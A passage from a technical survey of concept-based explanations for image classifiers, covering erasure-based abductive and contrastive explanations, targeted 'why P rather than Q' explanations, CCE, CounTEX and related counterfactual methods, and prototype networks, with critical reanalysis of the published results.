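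RIVAL10 has 2,000 pictures per class. EuroSAT has 27,000 satellite images in ten classes, such as rivers, pasture and annual crops. CLIP classified the images without further training, and the researchers trained only the last layer of the other networks. They chose behaviours at random, with at most 700 images in each, and applied all three erasers and all three search algorithms, except that they did not use SpLiCE with VGG19.

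The experiments used only images for which the full concept set counted as an explanation with every eraser. This filter removes images whose class changes before anything is erased. It also removes images whose class stays the same when every concept is erased, so it leaves out decisions that rest on something outside the list. In the size test, each eraser failed on up to a quarter of CLIP's images. If each failed on a different quarter, only 25% of the images would remain. The results therefore describe the images that suit the method, and an analyst should report how many images the filter removed.

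**Agreement between halves.** To check that the leading explanations were not accidents of a few images, the researchers split each behaviour at random and compared the *K* most frequent explanations from the two halves, *T*₁ and *T*₂:

agreement = |*T*₁ ∩ *T*₂| / |*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂|.

If four of the top five explanations are the same, the agreement is 4/6, or 0.67. The measure is strict, since two long explanations that differ by one concept count as entirely different. The leading explanations were usually stable for values of *K* up to five, most consistently with LEACE and the search limited to two concepts.

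Canizales and colleagues argue that this much agreement is very unlikely by chance and shows that the explanations are good. It does rule out chance, but both halves use the same concept vectors, the same maps to and from CLIP and the same eraser, so any error in these will recur in both. A program that output {taxi} for every car without running the network would also have perfect agreement, so faithfulness has to be checked separately. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, point out that this requires a surrogate, a simpler model that computes the output from the concepts. Refitting the maps on different images or using half of the caption templates would test stability more strictly.

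**Coverage by a few explanations.** The next measure is the largest share of images that *K* explanations can cover together. Finding the best *K* is NP-hard, so the researchers use a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the explanation that covers the most remaining images. Suppose {wheels} covers six of ten images, {taxi} covers five of the same six, and {road} covers three others. The two most frequent explanations, {wheels} and {taxi}, cover six images together, but the greedy method picks {wheels} and {road}, which cover nine.

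For each of the four behaviours the paper discusses in most detail, at least one eraser reached full coverage with five or fewer explanations, and the runners-up did so with ten or fewer. Across all the behaviours, ten were enough in most cases. No eraser was consistently best. Full coverage was always possible in principle, because the filter left only images that have an explanation, so the finding is the small number of explanations needed.

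When the researchers mixed several behaviours together, the coverage of individual explanations fell sharply. This suggests that the erasures did not just destroy the embedding, since that would have changed the class of deer, cars and frogs alike.

Explanations with one or two concepts tended to cover more images than longer ones, and Canizales and colleagues conclude that searching for large sets is unnecessary. But the comparison favours short sets, because one algorithm tests every set of up to two concepts on every image, while a longer set counts only for images where a search reached it. Some decisions also have no short explanation. For frogs that CLIP labelled correctly, the limited search with Ortho found an average of 0.1 contrastive explanations per image, so most frogs had none. The most common contrastive explanation for these frogs had six concepts and covered 10% of them.

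Finally, to assess plausibility, the researchers asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to mark every concept on the list as relevant or irrelevant to the behaviour. They call an explanation fully plausible when every concept with a plus was marked relevant and every concept with a minus was marked irrelevant. Most explanations were at least partly plausible. CLIP had the highest share, followed closely by ResNet18, and VGG19 had the lowest. The researchers suspect that VGG19's poor result comes from the maps to and from CLIP rather than the network's reasoning.

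Gemini received only the class names and the list of words, so its judgements reflect what people associate with a class. Its instructions gave "wet" as an example of a relevant concept for "ship", yet the paper lists water in ship pictures among the spurious concepts. For misclassified images, a concept counted as relevant if it was associated with either the true class or the predicted one, which makes it easier for an explanation to count as plausible. The measure also weights an explanation that covers one image the same as one that covers hundreds.

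Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, used a similar judge more carefully. They showed the judge each image and had three researchers score 192 of the same cases. The judge's scores had a rank correlation above 0.60 with the average human score on six of nine measures. Even a well-checked judge of this kind measures whether an explanation fits the image, not whether the network used it.

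### Reading the results for trucks and cars

For trucks that ResNet18 labelled as something else, these were the leading explanations:

| Eraser | Abductive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Ortho | {taxi (+)} 63%, {tail (−)} 45%, {whip (+)} 45% | {taxi (+)} 55%, {whip (+)} 48%, {civic (+), flight (−)} 33% |
| SpLiCE | {wagon (+), van (+), civic (+)} 10% | {van (+)} 65%, {civic (+)} 38%, {wagon (+)} 30% |
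| LEACE | none found | {civic (+)} 75%, {taxi (+)} 70%, {van (+)} 65%, {golf (+)} 58% |

The words "civic", "golf" and "whip" are probably relevant here, since the Civic and the Golf are car models and "whip" is slang for a car. CLIP learned from web captions, where such uses are common. This suggests that these trucks resemble smaller passenger vehicles. An analyst could then look separately at the trucks explained by {taxi} and those explained by {van} and, if they are pickups or delivery vans, add more trucks of those types to the training data.

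The contrastive sets do not show how to correct the errors, because erasing "taxi" changes the wrong label to a different one that may not be "truck". This group also includes trucks given any wrong label, so it makes sense to split it by predicted class first.

The group is also small. Every percentage in the table is consistent with 40 images, in which case 55% is 22 trucks, with a margin of error of about 15 points, and {taxi} at 55% covers only three more trucks than {whip} at 48%. Other groups of errors look even smaller. The coverages for deer that VGG19 mistook for cars are all multiples of a fifth, which suggests five images, too few to test whether an explanation is stable by splitting them into halves. The coverages for horses that CLIP mistook for cars are all multiples of a ninth, which suggests nine images.

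For correctly labelled cars, the results depend much more on the eraser:

| Eraser | Abductive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Ortho | {flight (−)} 88%, {taxi (+)} 86%, {drive (+), pet (−)} 85% | {drive (+), flight (−), animal (−), wild (−), hunter (−), farm (−)} 19% |
| SpLiCE | {wagon (+), continental (+), golf (+), civic (+)} 17% | {civic (+)} 47%, {wagon (+), civic (+)} 45% |
| LEACE | none found | {wheel (+), barrier (−)} 89%, {civic (+)} 88% |

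The explanation {flight (−)} means that the network still predicts "car" when the embedding keeps its below-average strength for "flight" and loses every other concept on the list. RIVAL10 includes planes and birds, so a lack of flight counts against those classes, but it hardly distinguishes a car from a cat. Perhaps "plane" narrowly beats "car" when every concept is erased, and keeping {flight (−)} reverses this. One can check which class the network predicts when all the concepts are erased. If it is usually "plane" or "bird", the explanation describes why the network favours "car" over that class more than it describes how the network recognises cars.

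### When the erasers disagree

The paper's appendix compares Ortho's {flight (−)} and {taxi (+)} with LEACE's {wheel (+), barrier (−)} and {civic (+)} as if all four were abductive. LEACE found no abductive explanations for cars, so its two sets are contrastive, and part of the difference comes from comparing two kinds of explanation.

LEACE and Ortho still lead to opposite conclusions about the same network and images when one compares only contrastive sets. With LEACE, erasing "civic" alone changes the label of 88% of the cars, which suggests that the decision is fragile. With Ortho, the most common contrastive set has six concepts and covers only 19% of the cars, which suggests that the network has plenty of other evidence for the label.

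The difference probably arises because the two erasers remove different things. Ortho is designed to preserve every other concept on the list, so erasing "civic" leaves "taxi" and "wagon" in place. LEACE also removes whatever usually accompanies the concept, which for "civic" may be much of what distinguishes a car. The LEACE result is therefore weak evidence that the network depends on anything specific to "civic".

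Agreement between erasers is more informative. For the trucks, "civic" appears in the leading contrastive sets of all three, and almost all the other positive concepts are also vehicles, so the vehicle theme is better supported than any single word. CLIP's explanations overlapped more than those of the other networks. For deer, {hunting (+)} was the leading abductive explanation with Ortho (74%) and the leading contrastive explanation with LEACE (58%). For frogs, {reptile (+)} led the abductive explanations with Ortho (94%) and the contrastive ones with SpLiCE (99%). When CLIP is the classifier, its embeddings need no translation, which may account for some of this consistency.

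### Comparing the two histograms

The histograms from a single eraser can also contradict each other. By duality, a set that really suffices shares at least one concept with every contrastive set. Suppose an abductive set *A* and a contrastive set *C* have no concept in common. Any image that has both is an image for which *A* does not strictly suffice, and the share of such images is at least

coverage(*A*) + coverage(*C*) − 1.

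Applying this to the published results for Ortho gives the following minimum shares, which could be off by about a point because the coverages are rounded:

| Network and images | Abductive set | Contrastive set | Images in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | {taxi} 86% | {drive, flight, animal, wild, hunter, farm} 19% | at least 5% |
| ResNet18, mislabelled trucks | {taxi} 63% | {whip} 48% | at least 11% |
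| ResNet18, annual crops | {plate} 99% | {brown} 100% | at least 99% |
| VGG19, annual crops | {modest} 96% | {memorial} 90% | at least 86% |
| VGG19, lakes mistaken for pasture | {fog, smoke, comet, duck} 96% | {sea} 100% | at least 96% |

On images of annual crops, ResNet18 keeps its label when every concept except "plate" is erased, but changes it when only "brown" is erased. Keeping "plate" is therefore not always enough to preserve the label, so for almost all of these images, {plate} is not an abductive explanation in the strict sense.

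The lakes are a particularly clear case, because they had the highest pass rate (99.1%) when Canizales and colleagues tested their abductive explanations by restoring random concepts. That test restores only ten concepts, so it stays close to full erasure. They avoided cases near the original embedding because they reasoned that the class would survive there anyway, but for the lakes, erasing a single concept from the original embedding is enough to change the class.

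An analyst can make this comparison from the published coverages without running the network. It can prove a conflict but can't rule one out, since two sets that each cover half the images may or may not overlap. The results for each image show whether there is a conflict.

### Tennis, jackets and modesty

The explanations for satellite images are the oddest. For annual crops, the abductive explanations with Ortho included {tennis (+), box (+)} for ResNet18, with 98% coverage. Those for VGG19 included {modest (+)}, {jacket (+)} and {ghost (+)}, with 96%, 88% and 86% coverage. CLIP's leading explanations for the same class included {fairy (+)} and {coal (+)}. For rivers that ResNet18 mistook for annual crops, {villa (+), kettle (+)} covered 30%.

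One possible reason is that the list comes from captions of everyday photographs, which rarely describe farmland from above, so the closest available word may be a poor fit. "Tennis" might respond to flat rectangles of a single colour, like courts seen from the air. Another is the centring, which subtracts the average satellite image, so a plus for "jacket" only means the picture is slightly closer to that word than other satellite images are. For VGG19, the damage from translating embeddings into CLIP's space and back may also contribute.

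A direction can also carry information about the class without being related to the concept it is named after. De Santis and colleagues replaced all the concept names in VLG-CBM, a bottleneck model, with random text, and the model could still predict correctly from only one or two of these concepts. Its annotation procedure had looked for each concept only in pictures of the class it was assigned to, so the labels revealed the class. Canizales and colleagues do not label pictures this way, but their explanations can also include directions that are useful to the head but have the wrong names.

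For ResNet18, erasing any one of "brown", "box", "tennis" or the negative "board" changed the label of every annual-crop image. When four concepts this different have the same effect, the size of the edit is a more likely cause than their meaning. Random edits of equal size would help to test this. Sorting the satellite images by their strength for "tennis" and comparing the top ones can help to show what the word stands for. Replacing "jacket" with "coat" is another quick test, because an explanation that depends on a word's meaning should still hold for a synonym.

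### Larger multimodal models

The networks in this experiment are small and old by 2026 standards. ResNet18 and VGG19 are designs from about 2015, and CLIP is from 2021. Current vision-language models take a picture and a question and write an answer. Canizales and colleagues leave these models to future work, noting that explanations would have to account for answers generated one word at a time.

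Other researchers have built some of the necessary parts. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, extracted concepts from the internal states of a large multimodal model and found them meaningful in both images and text. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to separate visual, textual and multimodal concepts. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, found that emotion vectors derived from text could change how a model interpreted an image, even though they had only modest cosine similarity to the vectors derived from images.

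The closest counterpart to abductive and contrastive tests is in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026), which covers nine models from the Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3 families. The test works as follows:

1. Show the model a national flag and ask for the country's capital. Ask the same question with a plain grey image, and keep the cases where only the flag leads to the right answer.
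2. Choose a set of directions that represent the country inside the model. For Canada, these include the directions for "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple".
3. To test necessity, replace the flag run's values along these directions with those from the grey run, and see whether the answer becomes wrong.
4. To test sufficiency, copy the values from the flag run into the grey run, and see whether the answer becomes right.

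In Qwen3-VL-8B, copying the values along up to 35 directions restored about 85% of the answers, but the directions were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of cases. Huang and Wang infer that other parts of the internal state may also support the answer, as road and windows can replace wheels in the car example. As models grew, necessity fell in all three families, while sufficiency rose in Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-VL2 but fell in Qwen3-VL. If larger models have more such alternatives, their contrastive explanations may need many concepts, and a search limited to pairs would miss those explanations.

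The choice of method also mattered in a related test, where Huang and Wang tried to change the answer from one capital to another by replacing the country. Using five directions per country, chosen to reconstruct the internal state, changed nearly every answer as intended, while using about eight directions for the country's name and its variants and translations changed fewer than half. Huang and Wang did not search for minimal sets, so their interventions have yet to be combined with the search algorithms.

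Using the values from a grey image avoids having to decide what zero strength means, which is difficult for erasure outside simple cases. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses LEACE only for disease symptoms, which a patient can lack. It treats erasure as ill-defined for gender or occupation because changing the concept means replacing one value with another.

One can also ask a multimodal model to explain its own classifications. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues had four models classify pictures from a few labelled examples under five sets of instructions. One set required the minimal set of visible features sufficient for the label, and the most formal required logical axioms. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.1% as the required explanations became more formal, so asking for an explanation can change the decision being explained. A model may also list features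 that its label did not depend on, and one would still have to remove them to check.

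## Explaining why one class rather than another

The contrastive explanations described so far show what would stop the model from classifying an image as "deer". Any change of class counts, so a set of concepts that changes the prediction to "frog" is as good as one that changes it to "horse". Someone who thought the animal was a horse would want to know specifically why the model chose "deer" rather than "horse".

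### Fact and foil

In the question "Why P rather than Q?", philosophers call P, which happened, the fact, and Q, which did not, the foil. Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that such a question is often easier to answer than a plain "Why P?", because the answer only has to cite a difference between P and Q. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) gives an example from vision. A spout may be enough to explain why a network labelled a vessel "teapot" rather than "vase", although it does not fully explain what makes the vessel a teapot. It would not explain why the network labelled it "teapot" rather than "watering can", since watering cans have spouts too.

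Tim Miller brought the idea to AI in a 2019 review of social science research. He observed that people usually have a foil in mind when they ask why something happened. They often leave it unsaid, because the listener can infer it from tone or background knowledge. When a program explains a classifier, either the user has to name the foil or the program has to choose one.

*Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (2018) describes an early attempt to answer such questions about pictures. The method found details that descriptions of the foil class often mention, checked which ones the picture lacked, and wrote a sentence about them. These sentences explained how the classes differ rather than why the classifier made its decision, since they were not meant to reflect the network's reasoning.

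### Fixing the target class

The formal definition needs only a small change. Let *t* be the target class, such as "horse". A set *X* of concepts is weakly contrastive for *t* if

there is a *b* with *b*ⱼ = 1 for all *j* outside *X* such that head(erase(*z*, *b*)) = *t*.

The untargeted definition has "≠ *k*" in place of "= *t*". As before, an explanation is a subset-minimal set that meets the condition.

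Suppose a network has three classes and computes their scores as follows, where each concept counts as 1 if kept and 0 if erased:

deer = 4·antlers + forest + hooves

horse = 3·hooves

bird = 3·forest + 1

| Concepts erased | Deer | Horse | Bird | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 3 | 4 | deer |
| antlers | 2 | 3 | 4 | bird |
| forest | 5 | 3 | 1 | deer |
| hooves | 5 | 0 | 4 | deer |
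| antlers, forest | 1 | 3 | 1 | horse |
| antlers, hooves | 1 | 0 | 4 | bird |
| forest, hooves | 4 | 0 | 1 | deer |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 1 | bird |

Erasing the antlers changes the label to "bird", so {antlers} is the only untargeted explanation. Changing the label to "horse" requires erasing both concepts in {antlers, forest}, because once the antlers are gone, the model predicts "bird" as long as the forest remains.

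One could object that birds are irrelevant to the question "Why a deer rather than a horse?" A looser condition, closer to that question, requires only that the score for "horse" overtake the score for "deer", whichever class comes first overall. {antlers} meets this condition, since erasing the antlers puts "horse" ahead of "deer" by 3 to 2. The looser condition is also easier to check. If the head computes weighted sums and the eraser is Ortho or SpLiCE, it can be checked exactly with the sum given earlier for a single rival. The stricter condition can't be checked this way, because one erasure has to put "horse" ahead of every other class at once, and a concept whose erasure helps "horse" against "deer" may hurt it against "bird".

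Fixing a target also breaks the duality with abductive explanations, but changing the abductive condition to match restores it. The concepts must now guarantee that the label is not "horse", rather than that it is "deer". The minimal sets are then {antlers} and {forest}, which are the minimal hitting sets of {antlers, forest}. The forest qualifies, although it hardly supports "deer", because keeping it lets "bird" score higher than "horse".

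A targeted explanation may not exist. If the network recognises horses by their manes, erasing concepts from a picture of a deer cannot add the mane needed to change the decision to "horse". Canizales and colleagues describe the contrastive sets for misclassified pictures as repairs that correct the decision, but their definition accepts a change to any class, including another wrong one. A method that aims for the right class must usually be able to add concepts as well as remove them.

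### Conceptual counterfactual explanations

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method of this kind, known as CCE. It takes a misclassified picture and its correct class *y*, and looks for changes in concepts that would make the network predict *y*. It works as follows:

1. Build a concept bank. For each of 170 concepts, such as "snow", "stripes" or "blurriness", collect 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without it. Train a linear classifier on their embeddings to get a concept vector *c*ᵢ, as in TCAV. Drop any concept that the classifier recognises with less than 70% accuracy on new pictures. This left 168.
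2. Rescale each vector. Let *d* be an embedding's signed distance from the classifier's boundary, which is positive on the concept's side, and let *d*ₘₐₓ be the largest distance among the training pictures. Multiplying *c*ᵢ by *d*ₘₐₓ gives a vector *c̃*ᵢ, so that one unit of "redness" is the largest amount seen in training.
3. Find weights *w* that minimise

The method chooses the *w*ᵢ to minimize −log Pr(*y* | *z* + Σ *w*ᵢ*c̃*ᵢ) + α Σ |*w*ᵢ| + β ‖*w*‖, keeping each *w*ᵢ between a lower and an upper limit.

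4. Rank the concepts by weight. A large positive weight means that adding the concept would help the network reach the right class, and a large negative weight means that removing it would.

The first term falls as the network becomes more confident in the right class. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, and the third discourages very large weights. Abid and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.01.

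The limits, which they call validity constraints, keep the changes realistic. If the picture already shows the concept, the upper limit is zero, since it would make little sense to blame a mistake on missing snow in a snowy picture. Otherwise, the embedding may move only as far as the most extreme training picture:

*w*ᵢ ≤ (*d*ₘₐₓ − *d*) / *d*ₘₐₓ.

If *d*ₘₐₓ is 4 and the picture lies at −1, the weight can be at most 1.25. The lower limit restricts removal in the same way, and is zero if the concept is already absent. Anyone implementing the method should check the formula for this limit, because the paper divides by the smallest distance, *d*ₘᵢₙ, which is normally negative. With *d*ₘᵢₙ = −4 and *d* = 1, the printed formula gives a limit of +1.25, which would prevent removal. Dividing by *d*ₘₐₓ gives a sensible negative limit. After each optimisation step, the method moves any weight outside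 its limits to the nearest allowed value.

The result is a ranking of concepts, not necessarily a minimal set, and the penalty can even keep the weights too small to change the class. To turn the ranking into a contrastive explanation, one can keep the few largest weights, set the others to zero, run the head to confirm that it predicts *y*, and then drop each remaining concept in turn to see whether the prediction holds.

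As with TCAV, if the head computes weighted sums, a one-unit change in a concept changes the class scores by the same amount in every picture. The rival classes that matter and the changes the limits allow vary between pictures.

### Tests with known shortcuts

Abid and colleagues tested the method on networks whose mistakes had a known cause. They trained 20 networks to tell apart cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. In each training set, one class always appeared with a particular cue, such as dogs with snow. They then collected 50 pictures of that class without the cue that the network had misclassified, and checked whether the method ranked the missing cue among its top three concepts.

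| Method | Cue in the top three | Typical rank of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2% | 82.7 |
| Sensitivity, as in TCAV | 0.3% | 76.5 |
| CoCoX, an earlier method | 73% | 4.6 |
| CCE on a network trained without the shortcut | 4% | 32.3 |
| CCE with one concept at a time | 91% | 2.0 |
| CCE | 95% | 1.9 |

The fourth row is the most important because it shows that the method rarely named the cue when the network had not learned the shortcut. Its explanations therefore depended on the network and not just on the lack of snow in the pictures. The watermark heat maps described at the beginning failed a similar test.

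Optimising all the concepts together improved the result only slightly, probably because each network had a single strong shortcut. The limits made more difference when a network had two shortcuts. One training set had 50 dogs with water and 50 with a bed. When the network misclassified a picture of a dog near water, the one-at-a-time version attributed the error to a lack of both water and beds, whereas the full method gave water a lower score.

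If the true cue was missing from the concept bank, CCE named concepts that resembled it or often appeared with it. Those concepts are helpful hints if the reader knows the bank is incomplete, but are otherwise misleading.

The medical results are weaker evidence. One network, trained only on frontal chest X-rays, misclassified 150 images taken from the side, and "lateral view" had the largest negative weight for all of them. But all 150 are lateral views, and Abid and colleagues do not report the weights for lateral images that the network classified correctly. If those weights were just as negative, the concept would describe the images without explaining the mistakes. For a network that diagnoses skin conditions, "dark skin type" was among the three most negative concepts in 23 of 24 misclassified pictures of allergic contact dermatitis on dark skin. The training data give this explanation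 some support, because they included only 24 pictures of the condition on dark skin, compared with 259 on the lightest skin tones.

### Concepts from text

CCE needs example pictures for every concept, and its results depend on which pictures are used. In *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) ran CCE twice, each time with a different random sample of 30 pictures per concept. The two rankings of the concepts had a very low correlation.

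CounTEX takes its concept directions from CLIP's text encoder. The vector for "striped" is the embedding of "A photo of striped object" minus the embedding of "A photo of object". The subtraction also removes the part that all texts share, which is the purpose of centring. Two small neural networks map embeddings into CLIP's space and back, and an extra training term penalises changes caused by the round trip. CounTEX then optimises the concept weights much as CCE does, with a penalty on the total movement, and stops as soon as the classifier predicts the target class.

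Rewording the captions hardly changed the rankings. This is a milder test than replacing the example pictures, since the new captions meant the same as the old ones. In another example, the task was to explain what would turn a green apple into a strawberry. CCE gave a large negative weight to "grass", which was not in the picture, while CounTEX gave one to "green".

A larger comparison of the methods used two datasets that list the attributes of each animal or bird species. Zebras have stripes and polar bears don't, so a good explanation for turning "zebra" into "polar bear" should rank "stripes" low. CounTEX had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81 on this test, and CCE had 0.58 to 0.71. However, the test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because it rewards explanations for matching the real differences between species. If a network told the animals apart by their backgrounds, a faithful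 explanation would score poorly.

*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) later compared CounTEX with a newer method on photographs labelled private or public. CounTEX changed many concepts at once, and its explanations were identical or very similar for a large share of the photographs. One likely reason for the similarity is that, with only two classes and a nearly linear head, the most efficient way to move towards the other class is almost the same for every photograph. CounTEX also lacks CCE's limits, which would at least prevent it from adding a concept that is already there.

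*Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) adapted the approach to chest X-rays. Its method, CoCoX, is unrelated to the CoCoX in the table above.

### Fault-lines and what people learned from them

CoCoX introduced fault-lines, which *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) developed further. A fault-line is a minimal set of concepts to add to or delete from a picture so that the network predicts a chosen alternative class. To change the prediction from goat to sheep, for example, one adds wool and removes the beard and horns. The method finds concepts by grouping image regions that influenced the network, uses TCAV to assign these concepts to classes, and then searches for a sparse set of changes to the activations.

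Because a network may have thousands of classes, the researchers also trained a program to choose the foil by estimating what the user already understands about the network. When the network labels someone "woman", the program explains why the label is not "deer" if the user doubts that the network can recognise people at all, or why it is not "man" if the user doubts only that the network can tell women from men.

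In a study with 150 non-experts and 60 people experienced in computer vision, participants first saw 25 pictures with the network's labels and one type of explanation. They then predicted the network's labels for eight new pictures without explanations.

| Explanation seen in training | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Grad-CAM heat maps | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| TCAV | 49.7% | 55.1% |
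| Fault-lines, without the program that chooses the foil | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines, with that program | 72.1% | 74.5% |

Most of the benefit came from the fault-lines, and choosing the foil added only 3 or 4 points. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the groups were small, with 12 non-experts or 5 experts each, and the researchers removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand. The reported standard deviation of 1.1 points around 72.1% is also puzzling. It is impossible if each score is the share of eight pictures that a participant got right, because such scores move in steps of 12.5 points.

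### Adding, removing and swapping concepts

In the CounTEX experiments, a classifier based on CLIP labelled a picture of a hippopotamus "rhinoceros". CounTEX gave "water" the highest positive weight and "field" the most negative one. In the training data, most rhinoceroses stood in fields, and hippopotamuses were often in water.

| Edit | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Remove "field" | Which evidence in the picture supported the wrong label? |
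| Add "water" | Which evidence for the right label was missing? |
| Replace "field" with "water" | Which difference made the network choose "rhinoceros" rather than "hippopotamus"? |

Only removing concepts fits the definitions in the earlier sections, and it may change the prediction to a third class, such as "elephant". Adding concepts can show that the prediction depended on something missing from the image, which removing them cannot. Swapping concepts most directly explains why the network predicted the fact rather than the foil, because it changes what the two classes do not share.

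Kim, Oh and colleagues used an image editor to replace the background with water while preserving the animal, and the network then predicted "hippopotamus". This is stronger evidence than a change in the embedding alone, since it confirms the explanation on an actual picture. But they tested only the swap, which removed the field and added water at the same time. Either change may have been enough by itself, or both may have been necessary. Running the classifier on three edits, one with only the field removed, one with only water added, and one with both changes, would distinguish these cases. If removing "field" is enough by itself, then {field} is the explanation.

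Adding a concept needs more care than removing one. Removal stops when the concept's strength reaches zero, but water can be added until the embedding resembles no real picture. The list of concepts must also exclude near-synonyms of the target class, such as "hippopotamus" itself, because adding them would always produce that class. A reasonable amount to add is the strength typical of correctly labelled hippopotamus images. As a control, one can add "water" to images of other animals and check that the model does not label them all as hippopotamuses.

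### Contrasting two classes in general

The foil can also apply to a whole class. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, studied why a ResNet50 network distinguishes Alaskan malamutes from Siberian huskies, two similar dog breeds. Their method for a single class extracts four concepts from pictures the network assigns to that class and shows each as a crop from a photograph. To test the explanation, they stack the four crops into one picture and check whether the network predicts the class. The explanation for malamutes failed this test because the network gave the stacked picture a probability of 0.42 for "husky" and 0.26 for "malamute".

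To contrast huskies with malamutes, the method collects the activations at the positions that contributed most to each label and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. It discards the activations on the husky side, weights the rest by their distance from the boundary, and extracts four concepts from them. The vision model gave the stacked crops from this version a probability of 0.81 for "malamute". Three of the four concepts showed grass, which suggests that the model uses grass as a shortcut.

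To test this, a patch of grass was pasted into 128 pictures that the network had labelled "husky". A black patch of the same size served as a control.

| Picture | Average probability of "husky" | Average probability of "malamute" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| With a black patch | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| With a grass patch | 0.117 | 0.100 |

Grass moved the probabilities in the expected direction, but only by about 0.03 compared with the black patch, so it accounts for at most a small part of the difference. Pasting in the only concept that showed a dog's head raised "malamute" to 0.325 but raised "husky" more, to 0.444, although the method had selected that concept as evidence for malamutes over huskies.

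A further test moved the activations of a picture along the direction for another class. In the last convolutional layer, this raised the average probability of that class from 0.000 to 0.995 at the best of ten step sizes, with ten random targets per starting class. The result confirms that the direction favours the target class, but it does not show that the network used the extracted concepts to decide between the two classes, because a large enough step in that layer overwhelms whatever was in the picture. In an earlier layer, the probability reached only 0.375.

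### Generating the contrasting picture

Another approach is to generate an image that the classifier would give the other label. *CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) does this with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. The classifier guides these steps towards the target class. To keep the change understandable, the method treats each channel of a chosen layer as a concept and uses only the channels with the largest gradients to guide the generator. It can also restrict each concept to one region of the image.

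The method takes the foil from a near miss, the most similar reference picture that the network labels differently. Similarity here depends on how the network's internal features contributed to its prediction. For a VGG16 network, 96% of generated pictures received the target label when the foil came from a near miss, compared with 85% when it came from similar class names. A nearby class is easier to reach, but it may not be the one the user had in mind.

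Limiting the guidance to 20 concepts lowered this share to 82%, and with ten concepts it was still above 75%. For a brambling that the network mistook for a junco, the method indicated that an orange chest, a slightly different feather pattern and a blue-grey head were missing.

The selected concepts do not account for every change, because Motzkus and colleagues lift the restriction to those concepts for the last 50 steps. They report that this makes the network more likely to predict the target class without visibly changing the picture's meaning. When foils were chosen the same way, pictures made with restricted concepts also differed from the originals by about 12% more, pixel by pixel, than unrestricted ones. "Minimal" therefore refers to the number of guiding concepts rather than the size of the pixel change.

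Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that methods using a generator explain one black box with another. If the generated brambling has an orange chest, the classifier may have required it to change the label, or the generator may have learned that bramblings look like that. Their alternative, which has no generator, finds the most similar picture of the target class and identifies the pixels that were enough for the classifier to give that picture its label. It then shifts a small region of the original picture towards those pixel values until the label changes. This removes the ambiguity, but the explanation is no longer in terms of concepts. With a generator, one can at least test whether the classifier needed each change by undoing it separately and seeing whether the label reverts.

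### Length and robustness

*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* examines how long contrastive explanations are and whether they remain stable when the picture changes slightly. It uses a VGG16 network that distinguishes only teapots from vases, so "not a teapot" means "a vase". For each picture, the method finds the most similar picture of the other class, ranks 512 internal features by how much they contributed to each prediction, and lists those that appear for only one of the two pictures.

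The study divided the features into four groups that each accounted for a quarter of the total contribution. The median explanation had about 17 features in the strongest group, 40 and 78 in the next two, and 100 in the weakest. The study concludes that highly relevant concepts lead to shorter explanations, but this follows largely from how it formed the groups. A quarter of the total takes about 13 features if each contributes 2%, but 125 if each contributes 0.2%. The lengths therefore do not show that strong features distinguish the classes better. Even the shortest explanations are about twice as long as most of those that Canizales and colleagues found, and someone still has to name their features.

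Turning the pictures upside down significantly changed the length of the explanations only in the weakest group. According to the results table, rotating the pictures by 10 degrees significantly changed the length in the other three groups, but according to the text, the change in the strongest group was not significant. Visual noise changed the length in all four groups. It made the explanations shorter according to the results section, but longer according to the discussion. The signs in the table support "longer" if they have the same meaning for noise as for the rotations.

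Length is a poor measure of robustness, because two explanations with 17 features each may have none in common. The study did not check which features changed. A better test would compare the features listed before and after the change, using the same agreement measure as for the two halves of a behaviour. It should also record whether the most similar picture of the other class stayed the same, because a new comparison picture can change the explanation even if the network processes the original picture the same way.

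## Networks built to decide through prototypes or concepts

All the explanations so far start from a trained classifier. Someone has to choose concepts for it, find their vectors and erase them, and each step can distort the result. One can instead design a network that computes its answer from prototypes or concepts, so that the explanation uses the same numbers as the decision. Such a network needs no erasers or maps to CLIP, but its design does not guarantee that a number labelled "curved beak" represents the beak, or that the few numbers a user sees were enough for the decision.

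### Prototype networks

ProtoPNet, a design from 2019, classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are parts of training pictures that are typical of a class. The encoder represents the picture as a grid of patches, for example 7 × 7, with a list of numbers for each. The network then works as follows:

1. Measure the distance *d* between every patch and every prototype.
2. Convert each distance into a similarity, log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. The closer the two are, the higher the similarity.
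3. For each prototype, keep only its highest similarity to any patch. This is the prototype's activation.
4. Compute a weighted sum of the activations for each class and pick the class with the highest sum.

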